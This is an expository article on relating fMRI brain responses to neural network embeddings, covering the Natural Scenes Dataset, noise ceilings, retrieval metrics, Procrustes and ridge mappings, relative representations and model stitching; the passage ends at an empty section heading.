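# Linking Brain and Model Representations: Semantic Alignment, Model Stitching and Retrieval

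## What does it mean to link a brain's representations to a model's?

Linking brain and model representations means finding a systematic relation between the activity that a picture, sentence or sound evokes in a person's brain and the numbers that an artificial neural network computes from the same input. The subject spans cognitive neuroscience, where researchers have long compared activity patterns across people and brain areas, and machine learning, where engineers face a similar problem when they combine two separately trained networks. Its best-known application is brain decoding, the attempt to work out from a scan what a person was looking at. It also bears on the older question of whether systems that deal with the same world end up organising it in similar ways.

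Most of the evidence comes from vision. For example, a person in a scanner might look at a photograph of a dog on a beach for three seconds. Analysis of the scan yields a list of perhaps fifteen thousand numbers, one for each small volume of tissue in the visual part of the brain. An image model processes the same photograph and yields a list of, say, 512 numbers. Neither list comes with labels, and there is no reason to expect the ninth number in one to correspond to the ninth number in the other. A link between the brain's lists and the model's has to hold for photographs in general, including ones not used to find it.

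### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen content of blood, not the firing of neurons. Active neurons consume oxygen, but nearby vessels usually deliver more than they use, and the scanner detects the surplus. This signal is an imperfect proxy for neural activity. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) estimated oxygen use alongside the ordinary fMRI signal in 40 people. In about 40% of the places where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use had changed in the opposite direction. Participants did mental arithmetic and recalled episodes from their lives, and the mismatches were especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions outside the visual cortex. Classical measurements in sensory areas support the usual reading of the signal, so fMRI is probably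 more reliable for picture viewing than the 40% figure suggests.

The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, 1.8 millimetres on a side in the dataset most used in this literature. Blood reacts slowly, so the effect of one picture lasts many seconds and overlaps with the effects of later pictures if a new one appears every four seconds. Researchers therefore fit a statistical model to the whole recording to estimate a beta, the size of one voxel's reaction to one showing of a picture. The fMRI response to that showing is the list of betas across all the chosen voxels.

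If a person sees the same picture of a dog twice, the two brain responses will differ, often by a lot. Prince, Charest and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the accuracy of single-trial fMRI response estimates using GLMsingle*, list head motion, scanner instability, the body's rhythms and thermal noise among the causes. They add that the problem is worse in experiments with thousands of pictures, because there is time to show each one only a few times. The standard remedy is to repeat each picture and average the responses. Kay, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*, define the signal as the average response expected over unlimited repetitions, and the noise as the variation from one repetition to the next. If the noise is independent across repetitions, averaging three responses cuts its variance to a third.

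The noise left after averaging trials can still mislead, because noise in one voxel tends to rise and fall with noise in others. Kay and colleagues show this by simulating two units with the signal set to zero. After averaging four trials, the units still appear to respond in a coordinated way, which an analyst could mistake for a fact about how the brain organises pictures.

How much of a voxel's behaviour could any model hope to predict? The noise ceiling answers this with a percentage. Allen, Naselaris and Kay (2022), in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset*, treat each response as a signal that depends only on the picture, plus random noise. They rescale each voxel's responses so that the total variance is 1. The variance across repeated showings of the same picture, averaged over all pictures, gives the noise variance, and whatever is left of the 1 is signal variance. Then, for an average over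 *n* showings:

noise ceiling = 100 × signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance ÷ *n*)

For visual cortex in their data, the average ceiling is 36% when *n* is 3. A perfect model of a voxel with that ceiling would reach a correlation of 0.60 with the measured averages. When *n* is 1, the same formula gives that voxel a ceiling of about 16%, or a correlation of 0.40. A study that averages three showings at test time therefore has much cleaner data than one that uses single showings, and their scores are not directly comparable.

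By convention, the formula also counts as noise any variation not caused by the photograph, including whether the person was attentive or remembered having seen the photograph before. Some of this variation may matter a great deal to the person, but it doesn't help identify which photograph was on the screen.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Those figures are based on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Allen and colleagues planned to show eight people 10,000 photographs each, three times per photograph, in 40 sessions over about a year. The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes that computer vision researchers have annotated in detail. Each person's set had 9,000 photographs that no other participant saw and 1,000 that all eight saw. Each photograph appeared for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap, and participants pressed a button to report whether they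 had seen it at any earlier point in the experiment.

Four of the eight people (numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7) finished all 40 sessions. Summer absences and the retirement of the scanner stopped the others at 30 or 32 sessions. As a result, all eight people saw only 515 of the 1,000 common photographs all three times, and the figure of 515 recurs throughout the literature. The dataset holds 213,000 trials with 70,566 distinct images.

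NSD is popular first because of its size. Allen and colleagues compared it with BOLD5000, the next largest collection of its kind, using a measure that gives more weight to trials with a cleaner signal, and found NSD about 22 times as large. NSD also offers up to 40 hours of data per person, and *Cephalonauts One* (2026), a paper introducing a speech dataset, notes that a decoder built for one person improves with more data from that person. The remaining reason is habit. *Neurons++* (2026), for instance, follows what had become the standard division, with the 1,000 shared images for testing and each person's own images for training. Most papers report on the four people with complete data. *NeuroFlow* (2026) does so with 27,000 training responses to 9,000 images and 3,000 test responses to the shared 1,000. Its voxel counts for the four are 15,724, 14,278, 13,039 and 12,682. Brains differ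 in size and folding, so two people's responses are lists of different lengths with no agreed order.

NSD also makes the field's results look somewhat better than they would on typical data. Allen and colleagues screened 14 people, invited the eight with the best data, and scanned them at 7 tesla, well above the field strength of ordinary hospital scanners. Repeated showings of a picture were also not equivalent, because the task made the first showing "new" and later ones "old". Allen and colleagues found reliable differences between brain activity for pictures correctly recognised as old and pictures correctly judged new. With all sessions pooled, these differences covered nearly the whole cortex in several participants.

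NSD's training and test photographs come from the same pool of everyday scenes, so a method can do well on NSD and still fail on other kinds of pictures. To reveal such failures, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues later released NSD-synthetic, which contains the same eight people's responses to 284 artificial images. The newer *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* uses NSD's noise-ceiling method and bases its estimates on 3,247 to 4,179 images per person. As of July 2026, *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) still described NSD as the largest open dataset pairing pictures with fMRI.

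### What the model produces

A neural network processes a photograph in stages, called layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers. The list that represents one item is its embedding. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the space that contains all of a system's embeddings is its latent space. Researchers often train an encoder that compresses fifteen thousand voxel values from a brain scan into a few hundred numbers, which are also an embedding.

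The space is useful because training tends to place items that the task treats alike close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. Doubling every number in an embedding does not change the similarity, which suits brain data, where the overall strength of a response can drift from one session to the next.

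The model that appears most often in this work is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one network for images and another for text, trained together on a very large number of captioned images. Training moved each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. As a result, CLIP's image embeddings reflect the content people mention when they describe a picture, such as a dog, a beach or a game of tennis, more than its exact pixels, which is why decoding researchers like CLIP as a target. In *Many Brains, One Geometry*, Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026) train a network to turn brain activity into the 512-number embedding of one CLIP version. They caution that CLIP's success in predicting activity in high-level visual cortex does not establish that distances in CLIP's space match distances in the cortex.

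### Why the coordinates do not match

Two networks trained separately, even on the same pictures and to the same accuracy, will not produce interchangeable embeddings. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, gives the example of a Persian cat that one model encodes as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91 and another as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. What each direction in an embedding represents depends partly on random starting values, architecture and the course of training, which are largely unrelated to what the pictures show.

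A toy case with two dimensions shows how the coordinates can disagree while the organisation is identical.

| Item | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Dog | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| Truck | (4, −3) | (3, 4) |

System B is system A after a quarter turn, so the similarities within each system are the same. Cat and dog have a cosine similarity of 0.96, dog and truck 0.28, and cat and truck 0. But the cat in A is at right angles to the cat in B and has exactly the coordinates of the truck in B, so comparing the raw numbers would match A's cat to B's truck. Rotations and reflections are orthogonal maps, which leave all distances and angles between items unchanged (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*). Whether a rotation should count as a real difference depends on the case. If each axis has its own meaning, such as "bright"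 to "dark", rotating the space destroys information that a reader of those axes would want.

To find the quarter turn, one has to know that some point in A and some point in B stand for the same thing. Items with a known counterpart in the other space are called anchors. In the toy case, the cat and the dog are enough to fix the rotation, which then places the truck correctly without anyone matching it by hand. For a brain and a model, the natural anchors are photographs that the person saw and the model also processed, and NSD supplies thousands per person. For two people, the anchors are the photographs both saw. Real cases are harder than the toy one because the two lists have different lengths, the brain's list is mostly noise on any single showing, and the spaces may not be related by a rotation or any other simple map.

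### Comparing, translating and substituting

Researchers use the word "linking" for three different undertakings, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

Comparing two systems means checking whether they arrange the same items in similar ways. The standard tool is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which tabulates the distance between every pair of items in each system, then correlates the two tables. In the toy case, taking one minus the cosine similarity as the distance, both systems have 0.04 for cat and dog, 0.72 for dog and truck, and 1 for cat and truck. The tables are identical and the correlation is 1, although no coordinate matches. Tables from real data can be much larger. Allen and colleagues computed one for each participant and brain area from averaged responses, and 10,000 pictures gave almost 50 million pairs. RSA is convenient because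 it needs no map between the systems, but it does need the same items in both. Correlated noise of the kind Kay and colleagues describe can also affect it, because noise shared between voxels can enter the distances.

Translation finds the point in CLIP's space that matches a new brain response, which an RSA score cannot do. Researchers fit a map, usually on anchors, and then test it on items left out of the fitting. They choose how flexible the map is, and that choice affects what a good result means. A rotation can only turn a space, so the space must already have the right shape, whereas a more flexible map can stretch some directions and discard others.

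Substitution goes further by using the translated numbers in a working system. Model stitching uses a simple map to connect the first part of one system to the last part of another, then tests whether the combined system still does its job. This tests function as well as geometry. Klabunde and colleagues point out that representations that look alike can lead to different outputs, and that two networks with much the same outputs can have quite different representations.

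### Scoring a translation by retrieval

Most studies judge a translation by retrieval, a matching test on held-out items. Suppose a person looks at five new photographs, and a fitted map translates each fMRI response into an image model's latent space. The table gives invented cosine similarities between each translated response and the model's embedding of each photograph.

| Response to | Dog | Cat | Horse | Boat | Kitchen |
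|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Cat | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Horse | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Boat | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Kitchen | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Image retrieval starts from a brain response and ranks the photographs, so it works along the rows. The response to the dog is closest to the cat photograph, and the dog photograph comes second. The boat comes third in its row, and the other three photographs come first in theirs. Top-1 accuracy, also written R@1, is the share of queries for which the correct candidate comes first, here three out of five, or 60%. Top-*k* accuracy is the share for which it is in the first *k* places, so top-2 accuracy is 80%. The mean rank is the average position of the correct candidate, here (2 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 1) ÷ 5 = 1.6, where 1 would be perfect.

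Brain retrieval starts from a photograph and ranks the brain responses down its column. Only the boat photograph retrieves the wrong response, because the response to the kitchen lies closer to it than the response to the boat does. Top-1 accuracy is 80% and the mean rank is 1.2. The same numbers give a different score in the other direction, so a paper that reports only one direction leaves out part of the result.

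A retrieval score means little without its chance level, the value that random ordering would give on average, which depends on the number of candidates. With *N* candidates, chance is *k* ÷ *N* for top-*k* accuracy and (*N* + 1) ÷ 2 for the mean rank. With five candidates, that is 20% for top-1, 40% for top-2 and a mean rank of 3. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) uses the 515 photographs that all eight NSD participants saw three times, so its chance levels are about 0.2% for top-1 accuracy and 258 for the mean rank. Khajehnejad and colleagues pool test images from seven datasets and give a chance level of 0.08% for top-10 accuracy, which implies roughly 12,500 candidates.

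A decoder can also beat chance with only coarse information. In the five-picture game, a decoder that could tell animals from everything else, and guessed within each group, would average 40% on top-1, twice the chance level, even if it couldn't tell a dog from a horse. Khajehnejad and colleagues raise the same concern about their pooled test, where a decoder that only identified which dataset a response came from could rule out most of the wrong pictures. They therefore also rank each response against pictures from its own dataset alone.

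## How can one representation space be mapped into another?

A retrieval test requires a fitted map, and fitting starts with the anchors. Their embeddings form the rows of two tables, X for the first space and Y for the second, with matching rows representing the same picture. The map should turn each row of X into something close to the matching row of Y. Most methods measure closeness by the sum of squared differences over all entries, which is ‖XR − Y‖² if the map is multiplication by a matrix R.

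The methods differ mainly in which transformations of the space they allow. A two-dimensional example can illustrate all of them.

| Item | Space X | Space Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (anchor) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Car (anchor) | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| Dog | (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.25, 0.85) |
| Truck | | (−1.8, 0.3) |

Only the cat and the car are used to fit the map. A good map should lead from the dog in X to the dog in Y, and the truck serves as a wrong answer. The dog in Y is slightly away from where an exact copy of X's layout would put it, as items in real data are.

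### How much freedom should the map have?

| Map | Quantity to minimise | What it assumes about the two spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | ‖XR − Y‖², with RᵀR = I | They have the same shape, and only the orientation differs |
| Linear | ‖XW − Y‖² | Each coordinate in Y is a weighted sum of the coordinates in X |
| Ridge | ‖XW − Y‖² + α‖W‖² | The same, and small weights are more plausible than large ones |
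| Affine | ‖XW + b − Y‖² | The same as linear, but the whole space may also have shifted by b |

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and the condition RᵀR = I makes R a rotation or reflection. The affine map adds the shift b, a single row of numbers, to every item.

Between two spaces of 512 dimensions, a linear map has 262,144 adjustable weights and an affine map has 512 more. An orthogonal map has 130,816 degrees of freedom, about half as many, but it is much more constrained than that suggests because it cannot magnify any direction. A linear map can magnify a direction in which the items of X barely differ until it matches a major distinction in Y. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers the maps in the same order for face-recognition models, and adds a ridge penalty to prevent overfitting when training samples are limited.

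The best linear map has a closed form, W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. In the example, W = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] (listed by row), which maps both anchors exactly to their counterparts. An exact fit is expected here, because two anchors in two dimensions nearly always allow one, however noisy they are.

Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Functional Maps*, show that a linear map can fail badly with real embeddings. They matched two published sets of 300-dimensional English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, and scored the result by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, so a perfect score is 1. The linear map scored 0.77 with 150 anchors, 0.74 with 200 and 0.01 with 300. The orthogonal map scored 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97 with the same numbers of anchors. The linear map's score drops when the number of anchors equals the number of dimensions. Exactly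 one linear map then fits every anchor, and it has to reproduce all their errors, usually with very large weights.

Ridge regression prevents this by adding a penalty, which changes the solution to W = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹XᵀY. If the anchors' spread (the singular value) along a direction of X is *s*, ridge multiplies the linear map's output for that direction by *s*² ÷ (*s*² + α). In the example, the spread is 1 along the cat's axis and 2 along the car's. With α = 1, ridge halves the output along the cat's axis and multiplies the output along the car's by four fifths, so the dog lands at (−0.16, 0.45) instead of (−0.2, 0.9). By cosine similarity, the dog is still the closest candidate.

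Shrinkage is the main reason to use ridge regression on brain data. Every NSD participant has more voxels than training photographs, so infinitely many linear maps fit the anchors perfectly, and most of them fit the noise. Using a rotation does not solve this, because it preserves every distance, including those that exist only because of noise. Ridge suppresses the directions in which responses vary least. This assumes that those directions are also the noisiest, which may not hold when noise is correlated across voxels.

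### Solving for the best rotation

Procrustes analysis finds the best orthogonal map without any trial and error. Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966, and the derivation is short. Expanding the squared error gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖XR‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation does not change lengths, so ‖XR‖² equals ‖X‖² whatever R is. Only the last term depends on R, and the task becomes to make tr(RᵀXᵀY) as large as possible.

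The next step uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this for XᵀY, and using the fact that a trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, gives

tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ΣVᵀRᵀU) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …

Here z₁₁, z₂₂ and so on are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is also orthogonal and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity. Solving VᵀRᵀU = I for R gives R = UVᵀ. Papers that store items as columns instead of rows decompose YXᵀ and multiply from the left, so their solution is the transpose of this one.

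In the example, XᵀY = [[0, 1], [−4, 0]]. Its decomposition has U = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], singular values 4 and 1, and V equal to the identity, so

R = UVᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

This is a quarter turn, which sends the cat from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the car from (0, 2) to (−2, 0). Both tables have a squared size of 5, so the leftover error is 5 + 5 − 2 × (4 + 1) = 0.

The dog is the main test of R. Multiplying its embedding (0.9, 0.2) by R gives (−0.2, 0.9). The result has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the dog in Y, 0.976 with the cat and 0.374 with the truck, so the dog ranks first by a narrow margin. Ranking by dot product would have put the cat first (0.90 against 0.815 for the dog) because the cat's embedding is longer.

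A rotation can sometimes be enough to map one embedding space into another. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual training objectives for embedding models depend only on distances or dot products between embeddings. Rotating the whole space leaves the objective unchanged, so training doesn't favor any one orientation. They also prove that if two spaces have similar dot products, a rotation can roughly align them. If the dot products between pairs of items differ from one space to the other by a root-mean-square amount δ, then after the best rotation the average squared distance between matching items is at most √(2D) × δ, where D is the number of dimensions.

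The theorem is useful because anyone can measure δ on the anchors before fitting anything. With 512 dimensions, √(2D) is 32, so for embeddings of length 1, a δ of 0.01 guarantees an average squared distance below 0.32, against about 2 for unrelated items. A δ of 0.1 gives a limit of 3.2, which even unrelated items would typically meet. Two spaces that agree only loosely may still align well, because the limit describes the worst case.

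Maystre and colleagues tried the method on a film recommender that they retrained on fresh ratings each month. Each retraining gives the embeddings new coordinates, so software built on the old ones stops working. Rotating the new embeddings back onto the old ones recovered each film's list of similar films better than any other alignment method they tried. The rotation also beat an unconstrained linear map when they applied old genre classifiers to new embeddings, although methods that changed the training did better than both on that task.

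### Scale, origin and unequal dimensions

Two spaces may have the same shape but different sizes. The best single scaling factor to apply after the rotation is (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) ÷ ‖X‖², which in the example is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. If every embedding in Y were three times as long, the rotation would stay the same and the factor would be 3. The factor doesn't affect retrieval by cosine similarity, but it may affect a network that receives the translated embedding.

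A rotation turns the space around its origin, so it can't correct an offset between the two clouds of points. Subtracting each space's average anchor before the rotation and adding the target's average back afterward fixes this. The affine map corrects the offset automatically because its best shift b is the average of Y minus the mapped average of X.

No square rotation exists between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) pads the shorter embeddings with zeros, which changes no distances. If the target space is the smaller one, the padding must be removed after the rotation, and whatever the rotation moved into those coordinates is lost. When a large space is mapped into a small one, the whole operation is therefore a projection, and the claim that the spaces "differ only by a rotation" is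 weaker than it appears.

### Describing items by their anchors

It is possible to skip the map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace each embedding *x* by its cosine similarities to a fixed list of anchors *a*₁ to *a*ₖ:

r(*x*) = (cos(*x*, *a*₁), cos(*x*, *a*₂), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₖ))

In space X, the dog's similarity is 0.98 to the cat and 0.22 to the car, so its relative representation is (0.98, 0.22). The same calculation in space Y, with Y's own cat and car, gives (0.96, 0.28). The two nearly agree without any fitting, although the raw coordinates have nothing in common. In Y, the cat's relative representation is (1, 0) and the truck's is (0.16, 0.99), so the nearest match in Y for the dog from X is again the dog.

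This works because angles do not change when a space is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, though they do change when the origin shifts. The new embedding has one number per anchor, so spaces of different dimension can be compared directly. The method still requires knowing which items correspond, and any network that uses the new embeddings must be trained on them.

Moschella and colleagues first tested relative representations on FastText and Word2Vec embeddings, using 300 random anchors and about 20,000 shared words. The average cosine similarity between a word's two embeddings was 0.01 in raw coordinates and 0.86 in relative form. In relative form, a word's closest match in the other space was nearly always itself (mean reciprocal rank 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other).

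They then joined parts of different networks, training a classifier on the relative representations from one image encoder and running it, unchanged, on those from another. They call this zero-shot stitching because the joined network needs no training. The classifier had to sort photographs into the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. When built on the vision transformer ViT-base, it scored 93 out of 100 on the ordinary embeddings and 92 on the relative ones. With a smaller transformer supplying the embeddings it scored 84, and with RexNet, a convolutional network, 77. Switching encoders lowered scores much more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 finer categories and where the corresponding scores were 81, 79, 48 and 31.

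Scores on the broad categories fell most for classifiers trained on RexNet, from 82 with RexNet's own ordinary embeddings to between 53 and 60 with embeddings from the transformers. RexNet was the only encoder with more dimensions than there were anchors, so its relative representation had to discard some information. Moschella and colleagues also found that accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose steadily with the number of anchors.

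The anchors in the two spaces can be different items, even in different media, as long as they correspond. For product reviews in several languages, Moschella and colleagues used machine-translated reviews as anchors. A classifier trained only on English reviews scored 92 on English. On embeddings from a Spanish language model, it scored 44 with raw coordinates and 83 with relative ones. With a Japanese model, the scores were 49 and 66. Maiorca's thesis applies the same idea to fMRI responses from several people who saw the same stimuli.

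### Translating directly, and what it costs

Maiorca and colleagues removed the need for a classifier trained on relative representations. They used the methods described above to estimate a map directly from one space to the other, then passed the mapped embeddings to a classifier trained only on ordinary embeddings from its own encoder. Earlier work had trained a connecting layer for this purpose, which raises the question of how much the layer itself contributes to the result.

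Their main test used six pretrained image encoders and a similar number of pretrained language models. They fitted a linear classifier for each task and encoder, then replaced the encoder with others. They used about as many anchors as dimensions. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, TREC of questions to sort by type, and DBpedia of encyclopaedia entries.

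| Task | Own encoder | No map | Relative | Orthogonal | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

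The orthogonal map scores 2 to 12 points lower than the original pairing, and without a map the classifiers are close to guessing. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the relation between these encoders is mostly orthogonal. Their preprocessing weakens this conclusion a little, because they rescaled every coordinate to the same spread before fitting and undid the scaling on the target's side afterwards. The full path from one space to the other is therefore a stretch, a rotation and another stretch. But when they instead only scaled every embedding to length 1, the orthogonal map still scored 0.68 on the 100-class task, compared with 0.69 for the affine map. The conclusion seems to hold, at least for images.

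The affine map beats the linear one throughout, which is odd because both spaces were already centred, so no extra shift was needed. The difference probably comes from the fitting. Maiorca and colleagues fitted the linear map by exact least squares with about as many anchors as dimensions, the same condition under which the linear map collapsed on word embeddings. They fitted the affine map by gradual optimisation, which tends to stop before the weights become extreme.

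A map that works for classification may not be accurate enough for reconstruction. Maiorca and colleagues trained the same autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) twice from different random starts, and translated between the two 500-dimensional spaces with 1,000 anchors. On MNIST, the average cosine similarity between the translated embeddings and the correct ones was 0.94 with the affine map and 0.90 with the orthogonal map, so the two spaces differed by more than a rotation. The choice of map barely affected the rebuilt digits, with a reconstruction error of 0.02 for either map and 0.14 without one.

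Translation between text and images is closer to the brain problem because the two sides process different kinds of input. Maiorca and colleagues used news items that each had a text and a picture, and fitted an orthogonal map from text embeddings to an image model's space with 2,000 anchors. They then gave the translated text embeddings to classifiers that had learned to recognise the news category from pictures. The classifiers did better on the translated text than on the pictures they had learned from. An article's text presumably indicates its topic more reliably than its photograph does, and the map only had to put each article in the right region of the space.

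*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how often a map between two encoders could find the right caption for each of 1,000 photographs. The encoders were DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and MiniLM, a sentence model trained without images. An orthogonal map found the right caption 2.1% of the time with 20 anchor pairs, 12.1% with 100 and 55.5% with 500, where chance is 0.1%. The 55.5% is probably too high, because the anchors appear to come from the same 1,000 pairs as the test. If so, the map had already been fitted to half of the test pairs at 500 anchors. With 100 anchors, relative representations did about as well as the orthogonal map, at 13.4%.

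### When anchors are scarce

Suppose that in the small example only the cat is an anchor. A quarter turn and the reflection that swaps the two coordinates both send (1, 0) to (0, 1), so both fit the anchor perfectly. But the quarter turn sends the dog to (−0.2, 0.9), while the reflection sends it to (0.2, 0.9), which is closer to the cat in Y than to the dog. In general, *k* anchors can fix a rotation in at most *k* directions, and the rest is arbitrary. This is why, on the 300-dimensional word embeddings, Fumero and colleagues got a mean reciprocal rank of 0.01 from the orthogonal map with 10 anchors, 0.15 with 50 and 0.60 with 100.

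Fumero and colleagues' own method, latent functional maps, gets more information from each anchor by also using the items that have no known counterpart. In each space, they connect every item to its nearest neighbours to form a network, then calculate the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every point in the network, and the first few vary slowly across it. They keep the first 50. They then describe each anchor by its distance to every point, and write this list of distances as a weighted sum of the 50 eigenvectors, so each anchor has 50 coefficients in each space.

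The method then finds a 50 × 50 matrix C that converts coefficients in one space into coefficients in the other. With the anchors' coefficients as the columns of A and B, it minimises ‖CA − B‖² plus penalties, one of which encourages C to map slow patterns to slow patterns. Maiorca adds in his thesis that dropping the fast patterns also filters noise. The method uses C to guess a partner for every point in the network, and ordinary Procrustes analysis can use all of these pairs as anchors.

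With five real anchors on the word embeddings, Procrustes analysis alone scored 0.01, and combining it with the functional map raised the score to 0.99. Across four image encoders and several classification tasks, the combination beat Procrustes analysis alone up to about 50 anchors, after which the two performed similarly. Photographs of 200 bird species were a harder test. Retrieval between two image models had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.05 with the functional map and 0.00 without it at 5 anchors, 0.24 and 0.06 at 50 anchors, and 0.34 and 0.33 at 250.

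The success on words depends on every point in one network having a true match in the other. This held, even where the method was not given the matches, because Fumero and colleagues built both networks from the same 2,000 words. They acknowledge that the framework assumes a full correspondence and does not directly handle spaces that only partly correspond.

Functional maps also assume that the two networks' representations have nearly the same shape, which is not true between images and text. In Sarkar's caption test, functional maps scored lower than Procrustes analysis at every number of anchors, and the gap widened as anchors were added: 0.9% against 2.1% with 20 anchors, and 4.3% against 55.5% with 500. Sarkar found that the image model and the sentence model had a similar amount of structure at each scale, but no single pattern in one corresponded to a single pattern in the other.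 The penalty that sends slow patterns to slow patterns therefore pushed the map in the wrong direction. With hundreds of real anchors, a method that uses them directly gains little from guesses about shape. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) recovers good rotations for simple image sets without any anchors, though spaces such as CLIP's often still need them.

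### When the space has stretched

Relative representations fail in a different way. Transformer embeddings often lie in a narrow cone far from the origin, much longer in some directions than in others. Within a model, their cosine similarities to the anchors are therefore all alike, and the similarities also change between models whose cones are stretched differently. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on small language models in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*. They represented template sentences in each model by their similarities to random anchors, then checked whether a sentence's representation in one model retrieved the same sentence in another. Top-1 accuracy from GPT-2 to Google's Gemma was 1.8%.

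Their remedy changes both ingredients. In place of the cosine they use

s(*x*, *a*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*a* − μ)

where μ is the average embedding in that space and Σ is now the covariance matrix, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. Dividing by the spread evens out the cone. If another model's space is an invertible affine copy of the first, so that every *x* becomes A*x* + *c*, the shift *c* cancels in the subtraction. The covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, its inverse cancels the two remaining copies of A, and the similarity does not change at all. An ordinary relative representation allows for a rotation and a change of size. This one allows for any linear stretch as well.

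Svendsen and colleagues also replace the random anchors with weighted averages of many items, choosing the weights so that the anchors cover the space without repeating one another. Averaging also cancels some of the quirks of individual items. With both changes, top-1 accuracy from GPT-2 to Gemma rose from 1.8% to 87.6%. In the 20-category photograph task, with RexNet supplying the embeddings and transformer-based classifiers on top, scores rose from 53–57 to 77–79, compared with 82 for RexNet's own classifier. Neither change is enough by itself, and the new similarity with random anchors often did worse than the old method.

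The improvement requires many shared items. Svendsen and colleagues report 300 anchors, but each is a mixture of items that both models must have processed, and performance levelled off only with 5,000 to 10,000 items, which is enough to fit a linear map directly. They also warn that the method is not guaranteed to work when the distortion between the spaces is strongly non-linear.

Dividing each direction by its spread also gives weak directions as much influence as strong ones, which is the opposite of what ridge regression does. This is a problem for fMRI because many of the weak directions may be noise. When there are more voxels than photographs, the covariance matrix cannot be inverted unless it is first blended with a simpler matrix, as Svendsen and colleagues do to keep their calculations stable.

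## What does stitching two networks together show?

So far, a translated embedding has only had to pass a retrieval test or suit a simple classifier. Model stitching is a harder test, because the translated numbers enter the middle of a second network, whose remaining layers must go on computing with them. Let f and g be two trained networks. Write f≤ᵢ for the first i layers of f, and g>ⱼ for the layers of g that come after layer j. For an input x, the stitched network computes

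h(x) = g>ⱼ(T(f≤ᵢ(x)))

The part taken from f is the sender, the part taken from g is the receiver, and T is the stitching layer between them. Both networks are frozen, meaning their weights stay as they were after the original training, and researchers fit only T. They usually make T an affine map. A convolutional network's activations at one layer form a grid over the image, with one number per channel at each position, and T applies the same affine map at every position. With 512 channels on each side, T has 262,656 adjustable numbers, however large the grid is. A common score is relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by g's own accuracy. If g alone classifies 90% of images correctly and the stitched network 81%, the relative accuracy is 0.9.

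### How the idea developed

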